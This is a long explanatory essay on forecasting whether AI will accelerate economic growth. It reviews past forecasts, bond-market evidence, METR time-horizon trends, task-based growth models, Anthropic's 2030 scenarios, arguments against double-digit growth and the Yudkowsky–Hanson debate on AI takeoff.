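Smith, Malthus and Ricardo ruled out lasting growth because the supply of land was fixed, not because they were extending a past trend. Wrigley thinks they correctly described how land limited the economy before coal. A forecaster can therefore understand how the present economy works and still miss a change in what limits growth.

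The inventor Ray Kurzweil erred in the other direction. He argued in a January 2001 essay that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, then widely regarded as its safe limit. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, checks this against output from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the one that began about seven years later was the deepest since the Great Depression.

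Computers improved enormously over those years, so the forecast went wrong in predicting how much they would raise output. Kurzweil later argued that the statistics leave out most of what digital technology provides. A computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. Many online services are free, so they add only their advertising revenue.

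The point is fair, but Kurzweil's own figures suggest that the missing value is too small to explain the forecast's error. He values the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at $287 billion, counting each hour at the minimum wage. That is about 1.4 per cent of American output that year, which was about $21 trillion. Because this value built up over some sixteen years, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. His estimate for all social media, just over $1 trillion, would add about 0.3 points. In a typical year, actual growth fell short of 3.5 per cent by more than one point.

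### Do interest rates know more?

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so bond prices might contain better forecasts than official projections do. In standard theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) depends on the growth that people expect:

r = ρ + θ · g

Here ρ measures how impatient people are, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. People who expect to be far richer in ten years want to spend some of that money now. They save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of 31 per cent.

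Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They pointed out that fear of extinction from AI would also raise rates, because people who expect humanity to die out have little reason to save. In the formula, the yearly chance of extinction is added to ρ. Because long-term real rates were low at the start of 2023, they concluded that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within about thirty years. They supported the theory with surveys from many countries, which showed that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates.

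This is useful evidence of what investors believed, but they can all be wrong together. A few people with better information can't easily move the market for thirty-year government bonds, and anyone who bets on explosive growth may wait decades to be paid. History offers no good test either. British growth in income per person rose by less than one percentage point during the Industrial Revolution, so with θ at 1 the formula implies that interest rates rose by less than a point. Wartime borrowing could easily have hidden a change that small.

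Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran a more recent test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They looked at American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In the theory, that means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried, or less hopeful, about extreme outcomes. The result is hard to interpret because there were few releases and other news also moves bond prices, but it doesn't support the idea that investors expected a boom.

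### How forecast errors grow

The cost of a particular technology is often easier to forecast than the productivity of a whole economy, and forecasters can estimate how large their errors are likely to be. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually large fall in one year leaves the technology cheaper from then on than it would otherwise have been.

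They tested the model by hindcasting. For each technology they went back to a past year, estimated the average rate of decline from the few years before it, forecast the years that followed, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They repeated this from every possible starting year. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the forecast error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from getting the average rate slightly wrong, an error that compounds every year and eventually dominates.

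If K is 10 per cent and the forecaster has five years of data, a forecast of next year's cost will typically be off by about 12 per cent. A forecast ten years ahead will typically be too high or too low by a factor of 1.7, and one twenty years ahead by a factor of 2.7. With twenty years of data, the error twenty years ahead falls to a factor of 1.9. Farmer and Lafond's full version also lets one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger. When they scaled the errors by each technology's volatility, the errors for all 53 technologies roughly followed the distribution that the model predicts.

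That is a much better record than the productivity forecasts have, because the forecaster knows in advance how far to trust each forecast. But the method needs years of cost data, so it can help predict when solar power will become cheaper than coal but can't predict an invention that has no cost history yet. The 53 technologies were also ones that somebody thought worth tracking, and their costs were falling.

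### The search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for cases in which a technology jumped far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions, many of them from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers produced 21 case studies and found data on 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building.

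AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. On that trend, it would now be 610. If a new design brings it to 800 instead, the extra 190 units are a 95-year jump, because they would have taken 95 years at the old rate. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

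Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and the table lists eight of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
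| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ship | about 400 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The other two were the George Washington Bridge and the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt. The pyramid shows a weakness of measuring leaps in years of earlier progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the height of the tallest structures had risen from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years. At that rate each metre took nearly 900 years, so almost any large stone building would have been a leap of many centuries.

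Forecasters could have predicted at least one of the jumps. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Rockets improved gradually for years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly far enough. Grace observes that someone who followed rocket speeds could have foreseen that the record would jump once rockets had the range. The record had jumped in much the same way in 1919, when aeroplanes, which had been getting faster since the Wright brothers, could finally fly far enough to compete with ocean liners.

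Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had a large and robust jump at some point, and 1.4 per cent of new data points produced one. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the base rate, because the researchers picked trends that people already suspected of jumping. Even that limit is uncertain, because the project followed some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

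The 21 case studies are also a poor guide to how often technologies that matter to the economy arrive abruptly. They leave out steam power, electricity and the computer, yet include the Great Eastern, which ran at a loss for years. They do include optical fibre, though the project found no jump in telecommunications capacity between 1840 and 2015 equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Fibre surprised much of the industry, but it arrived roughly when someone extending the long-run trend in capacity would have expected something like it.

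### Choosing the measure afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to advance abruptly, does not find smooth graphs reassuring. He argues that after a breakthrough, someone can always find a measure on which it looks gradual, but nobody at the time would have known to watch that measure.

In the case studies, how sudden an advance looks depends as much on the curve fitted to past data as on the measure used. Nuclear weapons were seven thousand years ahead of the past trend in energy per kilogram, but they were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. The size of British warships roughly followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. But the hyperbola would have predicted later ships badly, since a larger one took about forty years to appear.

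People looking for sudden change have the same freedom. The 2,085-year jump from the first transatlantic telegraph exists only for short messages. The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that forecasters on both sides should name the measure and the curve before the event. Then people can check who was right, though the forecasters may still pick something unimportant.

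### Forecasts of AI

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the leading model's horizon was about an hour. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the first published trend showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

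Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026 and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Extending the old trend from March 2025 would have given about 7 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but by these figures AI was about thirteen months ahead of the old trend.

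By AI Impacts' standard, that is far from a discontinuity. But the standard is very hard to meet when the trend is this fast, and a jump could transform the economy without meeting it. Ten years of progress at the old rate would be about seventeen doublings, enough to take the horizon from one hour to about 70 years of full-time work.

The faster pace also lasted longer than some people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after the January update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

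*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) shows how quickly a forecast can look wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and by March the forecast seemed much too low. November's 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though again on different tasks.

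The March estimate had a wide 95 per cent range, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the hardest tasks. Mistakes in analysis also matter more when a model can do most of the hardest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. In the January version, METR also had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

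In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares a wider range of forecasts with events over the eighteen months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

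| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
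| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effect on GDP | Most forecasters: none yet | None by October 2026 |

Todd blames his errors on two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often predicted a pace midway between the old and the new. He also assumed that test scores rise in a straight line. If scores grow exponentially, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

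These misses are good evidence about one period but weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI, because most of the misses have the same cause. If progress speeds up once, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, just as nearly every productivity forecast made around 1970 was too high. Some forecasts were also accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The same group's forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low.

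### From capability to the economy

The last row of the table matters most for growth. Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do but were right that it would not yet have a large effect on output. Kurzweil, by contrast, was right that computers would improve rapidly but wrong that this would raise economic growth. The trend in capability would not have been enough to predict the economy in either case.

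One reason is that test tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. METR has since added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

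Records of real work inside AI companies now allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore very roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But the two measures of time differ: METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast, which could account for most of the gap.

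The gap is wider for dependable work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times too high. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, it would lag by about eighteen months. Naam thinks the delay will be longer because the gap has been widening. Agents at OpenAI have still improved quickly on real work. In October, they completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long.

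Revenue is probably a better early sign of economic effects than any test score, because customers decide whether the work is worth paying for. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year, just under 0.1 per cent of world output. That revenue would have to double about seven more times to reach 10 per cent of world output. Hanson's warning applies here too, since nearly everything that grows much faster than the economy slows down long before reaching that share.

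Output will be the last measure to change. FAI fitted a simple model to American growth since late 2020 to see which quarterly results would be surprising. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5 per cent would be within the normal range, but one at 10 per cent would be well outside it. Unless the economy was recovering from a war, a financial crisis or an epidemic, a quarter at 10 per cent would be strong evidence that something had changed.

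## Whether AI could accelerate growth as earlier transformations did

Coal sped up British growth partly by replacing land as the economy's main source of energy. AI might replace human labour in a similar way. Output could then grow without needing more workers, just as nineteenth-century output grew without needing more fields.

Labour limits growth today in some of the ways land did in 1700. People cannot build more of either, and labour matters about as much now as land did then. Land had a weight of 0.54 in Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's model of England before the Industrial Revolution, and workers receive roughly 60 per cent of American income today.

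But coal mainly replaced land in one large use, supplying energy. People do thousands of kinds of work, and AI would have to take over most of them before labour stopped limiting output. If AI did, the effect could be larger than coal's. British industry still needed workers after land stopped limiting it, and a population takes decades to double, but machines that did people's work could multiply as fast as factories could build them.

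### When machines can do the work

In a standard model, output Y depends on the number of machines K and the number of workers L:

Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

If machines double and workers don't, output rises by only 26 per cent, which is why investment alone can't sustain growth in Solow's model.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens when machines can replace workers completely. The simplest case is

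Y = A · K + B · L

where A is what a machine produces in a year and B is what a worker produces. Doubling the machines now doubles everything except the workers' own contribution, which becomes a negligible part of the total. If people reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, growth approaches

s · A − d

Suppose each machine produces half its own value in a year (A = 0.5), people reinvest 40 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of machines wear out. Growth settles at 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15 per cent a year. This is fast, but the rate holds steady because A stays the same. If better technology doubles A, growth rises to 35 per cent, and if A keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

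*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast machines could multiply. It finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year if it concentrated on the industries needed to reproduce itself, even with no other improvement in technology. This rate is an upper limit, because the economy would have to put expansion ahead of nearly everything else.

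Investors may not want to expand that fast. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that rapid progress makes last year's AI obsolete, so investors need a higher return to offset its loss in value. If they reinvested 20 per cent of output instead of 40, growth in the example would fall from 15 to 5 per cent.

Land could also become the main limit again. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines replace labour but natural resources stay fixed, long-run output growth equals growth in total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the resources' share of income. They put that share below 5 per cent. TFP growth of 1 per cent a year would then support output growth of at least 20 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent when labour is fixed too. If resources took 20 per cent of income, output would grow by only 5 per cent a year. The formula assumes that the resources' share stays constant. If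 machines are a poor substitute for energy or minerals, that share rises as those resources become scarce, and growth eventually stops.

Rising wages could start this kind of growth without any breakthrough. Suppose a robot that can do one person's job costs twice a worker's wage. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year and the robot's cost doesn't change, firms start building robots after about 35 years. If the cost also falls by 10 per cent a year, they start after five or six. Output might grow at its usual rate until then.

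### When AI does the research

Automated research can make growth accelerate if better AI produces discoveries faster than discoveries become harder to make. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains this condition using a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026). A is now the efficiency of AI software, and its growth rate is

δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The number λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

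Once AI can do the research, L is computing power C multiplied by A, because more efficient software runs more artificial researchers on the same chips. The growth rate becomes

δ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, growth accelerates only when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the next improvement about 15 per cent faster. If β is 1 instead, each doubling makes it about 19 per cent slower. The difference λ − β plays the same role as B did in the model of accelerating population growth.

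Ord adds that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any finite date. This happens if each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The length of each round of improvement also limits growth. If an AI system takes three months to build its successor, only four successors can appear in a year, however much better each one is. Capability could reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of the rounds approached zero. Training runs and experiments take time, so Ord expects very fast progress to slow down when developers can't shorten the rounds any further.

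Even if AI software improved explosively, slower work such as testing designs and building factories could still hold back the economy.

### Tasks that stay slow

Economists who study automation often treat output as the result of many tasks. When AI takes over some of these tasks, the gain to the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In a hospital, for example, the elasticity between paperwork and nursing is low because completing more paperwork does little to make up for a shortage of nurses.

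Suppose half of all tasks produce an amount x and the other half an amount y, both starting at 1, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

Suppose output is 2/(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the amounts done of each half of the economy's tasks, and both start at 1. If AI makes the first half free, x becomes unlimited, 1/x falls to zero and output is 2y. Output doubles if the workers doing the other tasks carry on as before, and quadruples if all the freed workers join them, because y then rises to 2. Spread over 15 years, doubling is growth of 4.7 per cent a year and quadrupling is 9.7 per cent. Any growth after that depends on raising y further.

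The result is very sensitive to both assumptions, as the table shows. The lower figure in each range is for an economy where no workers move, and the higher figure is for one where they all do.

| Tasks that become free | Elasticity | Output afterwards, compared with 1 before | Growth per year over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 1.3 to 2.5 | 1.6 to 6.4% |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 to 4 | 4.7 to 9.7% |
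| Half | 0.8 | 16 to 32 | 20 to 26% |
| 90 per cent | 0.5 | 10 to 100 | 17 to 36% |

Researchers don't know the elasticity well enough to choose between these rows. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and reports other estimates ranging from below one to above one. If the elasticity is one or higher, making half the tasks free would remove the limit on output.

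Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an even lower elasticity. They find that machines in American industry have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automation therefore raises output gradually, as tasks move from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, while the tasks still done by people limit total output. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their paper implies that output would be about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Jones still thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the tasks that limit output.

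Potlogea and Ho, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, find much faster growth with Epoch AI's GATE model. In that model, growth can pass 20 per cent a year when AI has automated about 30 per cent of tasks, but passing 30 per cent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 per cent of them. They too find that the answer depends on how well tasks substitute for one another.

Growth also depends on how quickly the doubling happens. Over 15 years it gives 4.7 per cent a year, but over three years it gives 26 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu identify three sources of explosive growth: a short burst of automation, the rapid expansion of an AI workforce, and the return of the feedback loop that Kremer modelled. Weak links limit the size of a burst, but growth can still be very fast while it lasts.

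### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute and published them in September 2026. The scenarios cover the American economy up to the start of 2030. They are not predictions, and the paper assigns them no probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
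| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Growth of output in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the substantial scenario would be unusual. The fastest year of the dot-com boom, 1999, brought growth of 4.7 per cent.

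In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030, and businesses have 56 per cent more machines and buildings than they would without AI. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent. Korinek and colleagues consider that figure a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Still, growth in their model reaches 15 per cent a year without any explosion in research.

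The growth depends heavily on how fast businesses adopt AI, a rate that Korinek and colleagues assume rather than derive from the model. Their starting figures imply that AI affected about 1.4 per cent of tasks in mid-2026. To reach 30 per cent by 2030, that share has to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years, whereas steam and electricity took decades to spread. The model stops in 2030, so it can't show whether growth would stay at 15 per cent or fall back once the easiest tasks were done.

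### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that even explosive progress in AI would probably not bring explosive economic growth soon. They think AI capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be at least double the current American rate.

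They suggest considering how rich people will be before considering growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. At 16.6 per cent, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This comparison is a useful check on casual claims of 15 per cent growth, but it can't rule such growth out, because a few years of very fast growth wouldn't make anyone a hundred times richer.

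Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows double-digit growth. They argue that it would require all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI can produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't lead to cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

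If these five assumptions were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only 8 per cent. But they are not independent, since AI that could automate research would probably automate other work faster too. Growth of 10 or 15 per cent also doesn't require the assumption about research, as Anthropic's extreme scenario and Trammell and Korinek's simple model show. That assumption matters much more for the prediction by some people at AI companies that the economy will double every year.

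The scenario also weakens the claim that automation must reach the whole economy. It assumes that AI affects only 30 per cent of tasks and that none of the growth comes from better robots. But it does require firms to adopt AI quickly, and Moll and Imas have a stronger case for doubting that, given how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies.

Their doubt about spending is harder to answer. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the automated half of the economy gets cheaper so quickly that its share of spending falls from one half to nothing. People spend their money on what is still scarce, such as land, messy jobs that AI can't do, and services they want a human to provide. Trammell and Korinek's examples of such services are childcare, sport and religious services.

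Optimists can answer that machines could keep multiplying even if consumer services still needed people. Trammell and Korinek describe such an economy, in which automated factories build more automated factories. Building them would count as investment and raise GDP. It is less clear why investors would keep paying for new factories if consumers had little use for what the factories could eventually make.

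Demand might also fall if many workers lost their jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model. In their extreme scenario, total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI, while the income of capital owners is 81 per cent higher. There is enough income to buy the extra output, but capital owners have to spend or invest their share. So far AI firms are investing enormous sums. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that if their plans are rational, a standard investment model puts GDP 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030. The brief treats the 5-point figure as the most useful benchmark. These estimates show how much extra GDP would justify the firms' spending, and the firms may be wrong to expect it.

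Cyber incidents would have to be very frequent or very damaging to reduce growth from 15 to 5 per cent. An attack that permanently destroyed 5 per cent of output would lower average growth over 15 years by only about a third of a percentage point. Attacks could do more harm by making businesses afraid to give AI access to their systems, which would slow adoption.

Moll has bet money on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll and Ho win unless American GDP per person rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if the probability of such growth is above 20 per cent, so someone could take that side and still think fast growth probably won't happen.

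### What forecasters expect

Most economists and official forecasters expect much less than Moll and Imas's baseline. *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project American growth below 2 per cent a year for the next decade. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said in October 2026 that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to global growth, according to The Straits Times' *AI has potential to lift global growth by half a percentage point*. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 1.5 per cent to GDP over a decade, according to Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon*.

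Doubts about the technology explain only some of this caution. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public what would happen to growth if AI improved slowly, moderately or rapidly. *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that, even for rapid progress, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4 per cent a year.

| Who | What they expect | Source |
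|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | About 1.5% added to GDP over ten years | Business Today |
| Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve | American growth below 2% a year | *AI's phony war?* |
| Kristalina Georgieva, IMF | Up to 0.5 points a year added to world growth | The Straits Times |
| Economists, superforecasters and the public, if AI progresses rapidly | Growth of no more than 4% a year | *How fast is AI going to develop?* |
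| Ben Moll and Alex Imas | 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline | Moll and Imas |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could bring growth of 10–15% a year | Moll and Imas |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Growth could reach 30% a year and beyond | Moll and Imas |

Some of the figures describe what AI could do, and others what will probably happen. Even allowing for that difference, the range is far too wide to come from different readings of the same growth statistics. It mostly reflects different beliefs about how much work AI will take over, and how soon.

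Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from what they see around them. That is plausible, since programming has changed faster than most work. But forecasters who have seen 2 per cent growth throughout their careers may be making the same mistake.

### Signs that labour is no longer the limit

Labour's share of income is one of the simplest things to watch. In Anthropic's scenarios, it falls from 60 per cent to 59.4 per cent by 2030 if change is modest, and to 45.2 per cent if it is extreme. The speed of the fall matters, because the American share also fell by a little over four points in the four decades after 1980, without any acceleration in growth. A steady share wouldn't rule out fast growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines multiply rapidly and consumption grows quickly, but labour's share stays the same.

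In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether runaway growth was approaching. If it were, capital's share of income would be rising, productivity growth would be speeding up, and people would be spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest. He concluded from American data that such growth was not near. Productivity growth has risen since the 2010s, but its rise during the computer boom of 1995–2004 did not last.

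The spending test helps assess the argument about bottlenecks. If AI services keep getting cheaper and their share of all spending still rises, people are using them in place of other things. If the share levels off while prices keep falling, bottlenecks are probably still limiting growth. Revenue figures for AI companies are therefore more informative alongside prices.

English land rents rose only modestly after 1760, which showed that the economy depended less on land. The closest equivalent for AI would be wages in jobs that AI can't do. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the economy grows very fast, but wages outside office and professional work are 34 per cent higher than they would have been without AI, so the economy still depends heavily on human labour. If output boomed while the wages of electricians and nurses barely moved, that would be better evidence that machines were replacing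 labour throughout the economy.

GDP may be a poor guide to how much AI has changed. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* argues that if we compare possible futures with different technologies, the one with faster GDP growth will often not be the more prosperous. Growth figures would still matter for settling bets, but slow growth wouldn't prove that AI had changed little.

The parallel with coal, which needed very little land, also suggests looking at how much labour it takes to supply AI. An AI company may need few employees for each dollar it earns, but producing its chips, data centres and electricity also takes labour. Suppose that out of $100 of revenue, a company spends $10 on wages, $60 on chips and buildings and $10 on electricity, and keeps $20 as profit. If wages further up the supply chain account for 40 per cent of the spending on chips and buildings and 20 per cent of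 the spending on electricity, workers receive $36 in total, including the $10 the company pays its own employees.

Economists could estimate that total for each year by tracing spending through chip factories, construction firms, power stations and mines. If it fell steadily while AI grew into a large part of the economy, AI would be escaping the limit on labour much as coal escaped the limit on land. If it stayed near a third, AI could expand only as fast as its suppliers found more workers or made existing ones more productive.

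## Whether economic history is the right comparison for AI at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks economic history is a poor guide to machines that could redesign their own minds, because people still did the inventing after coal, steam and computers changed how they worked. Robin Hanson thinks economic history is the best guide we have. The two debated this in a series of blog posts that began in 2008 and in person in 2011, and the exchange later became a book.

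Yudkowsky and Hanson both expect AI to transform the world. Yudkowsky expects "foom", in which a single AI improves itself within weeks or even hours until it is far more capable than anything else. Hanson expects many AIs and their owners to speed up together over roughly a decade.

### Hanson's three cases

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson takes an outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases instead of from how AI works. He counts three times when growth suddenly became much faster and stayed so: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He concludes that such events are very rare, and that each spread its gains more equally than the one before. He thinks all three came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, which makes it less likely that one AI could get far ahead by not sharing its discoveries.

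Hanson calls this evidence "useful if weak". He says that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the past few million years, but growth has jumped only three times. One new factor, such as AI's ability to redesign itself, is therefore unlikely to cause a jump. If there had been sixty such factors, a new one would have about a 5 per cent chance of causing a jump. With only three jumps, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent, and there is no agreed list of factors to count.

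Yudkowsky answers that past rates of progress depended on human brains. Scott Alexander retells one of Yudkowsky's examples in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Engineers had been doubling the density of transistors about every 18 months, and Ray Kurzweil expected that pace to continue even after machines became far more intelligent than people. But that was the pace of human engineers, and a mind running a million times as fast would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds.

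This is a good reason not to assume that an old rate will continue after a change in who does the research. But it doesn't tell us the new rate, because, as Alexander notes, something other than thinking would soon limit such fast minds. The arrival of humans, one of Hanson's own cases, fits Yudkowsky's argument better than Hanson's. It was a change in intelligence, and by Hanson's account its gains were shared less equally than those of his other two cases.

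### Choosing the past cases

Yudkowsky's other objection is that forecasters can pick whichever past cases suit them. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Their earlier essays, which they said they had also finished one day before the deadline, were a much better guide than their plans.

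Yudkowsky accepts outside views of this kind because one student's essays are similar to each other, like balls drawn from the same barrel. He doesn't think farming and self-improving AI are similar in that way. If he had to compare AI with something, he would pick the origin of life and the point when human design began to do what only evolution had done before. Another writer on the same website compared AI with prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky calls this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis".

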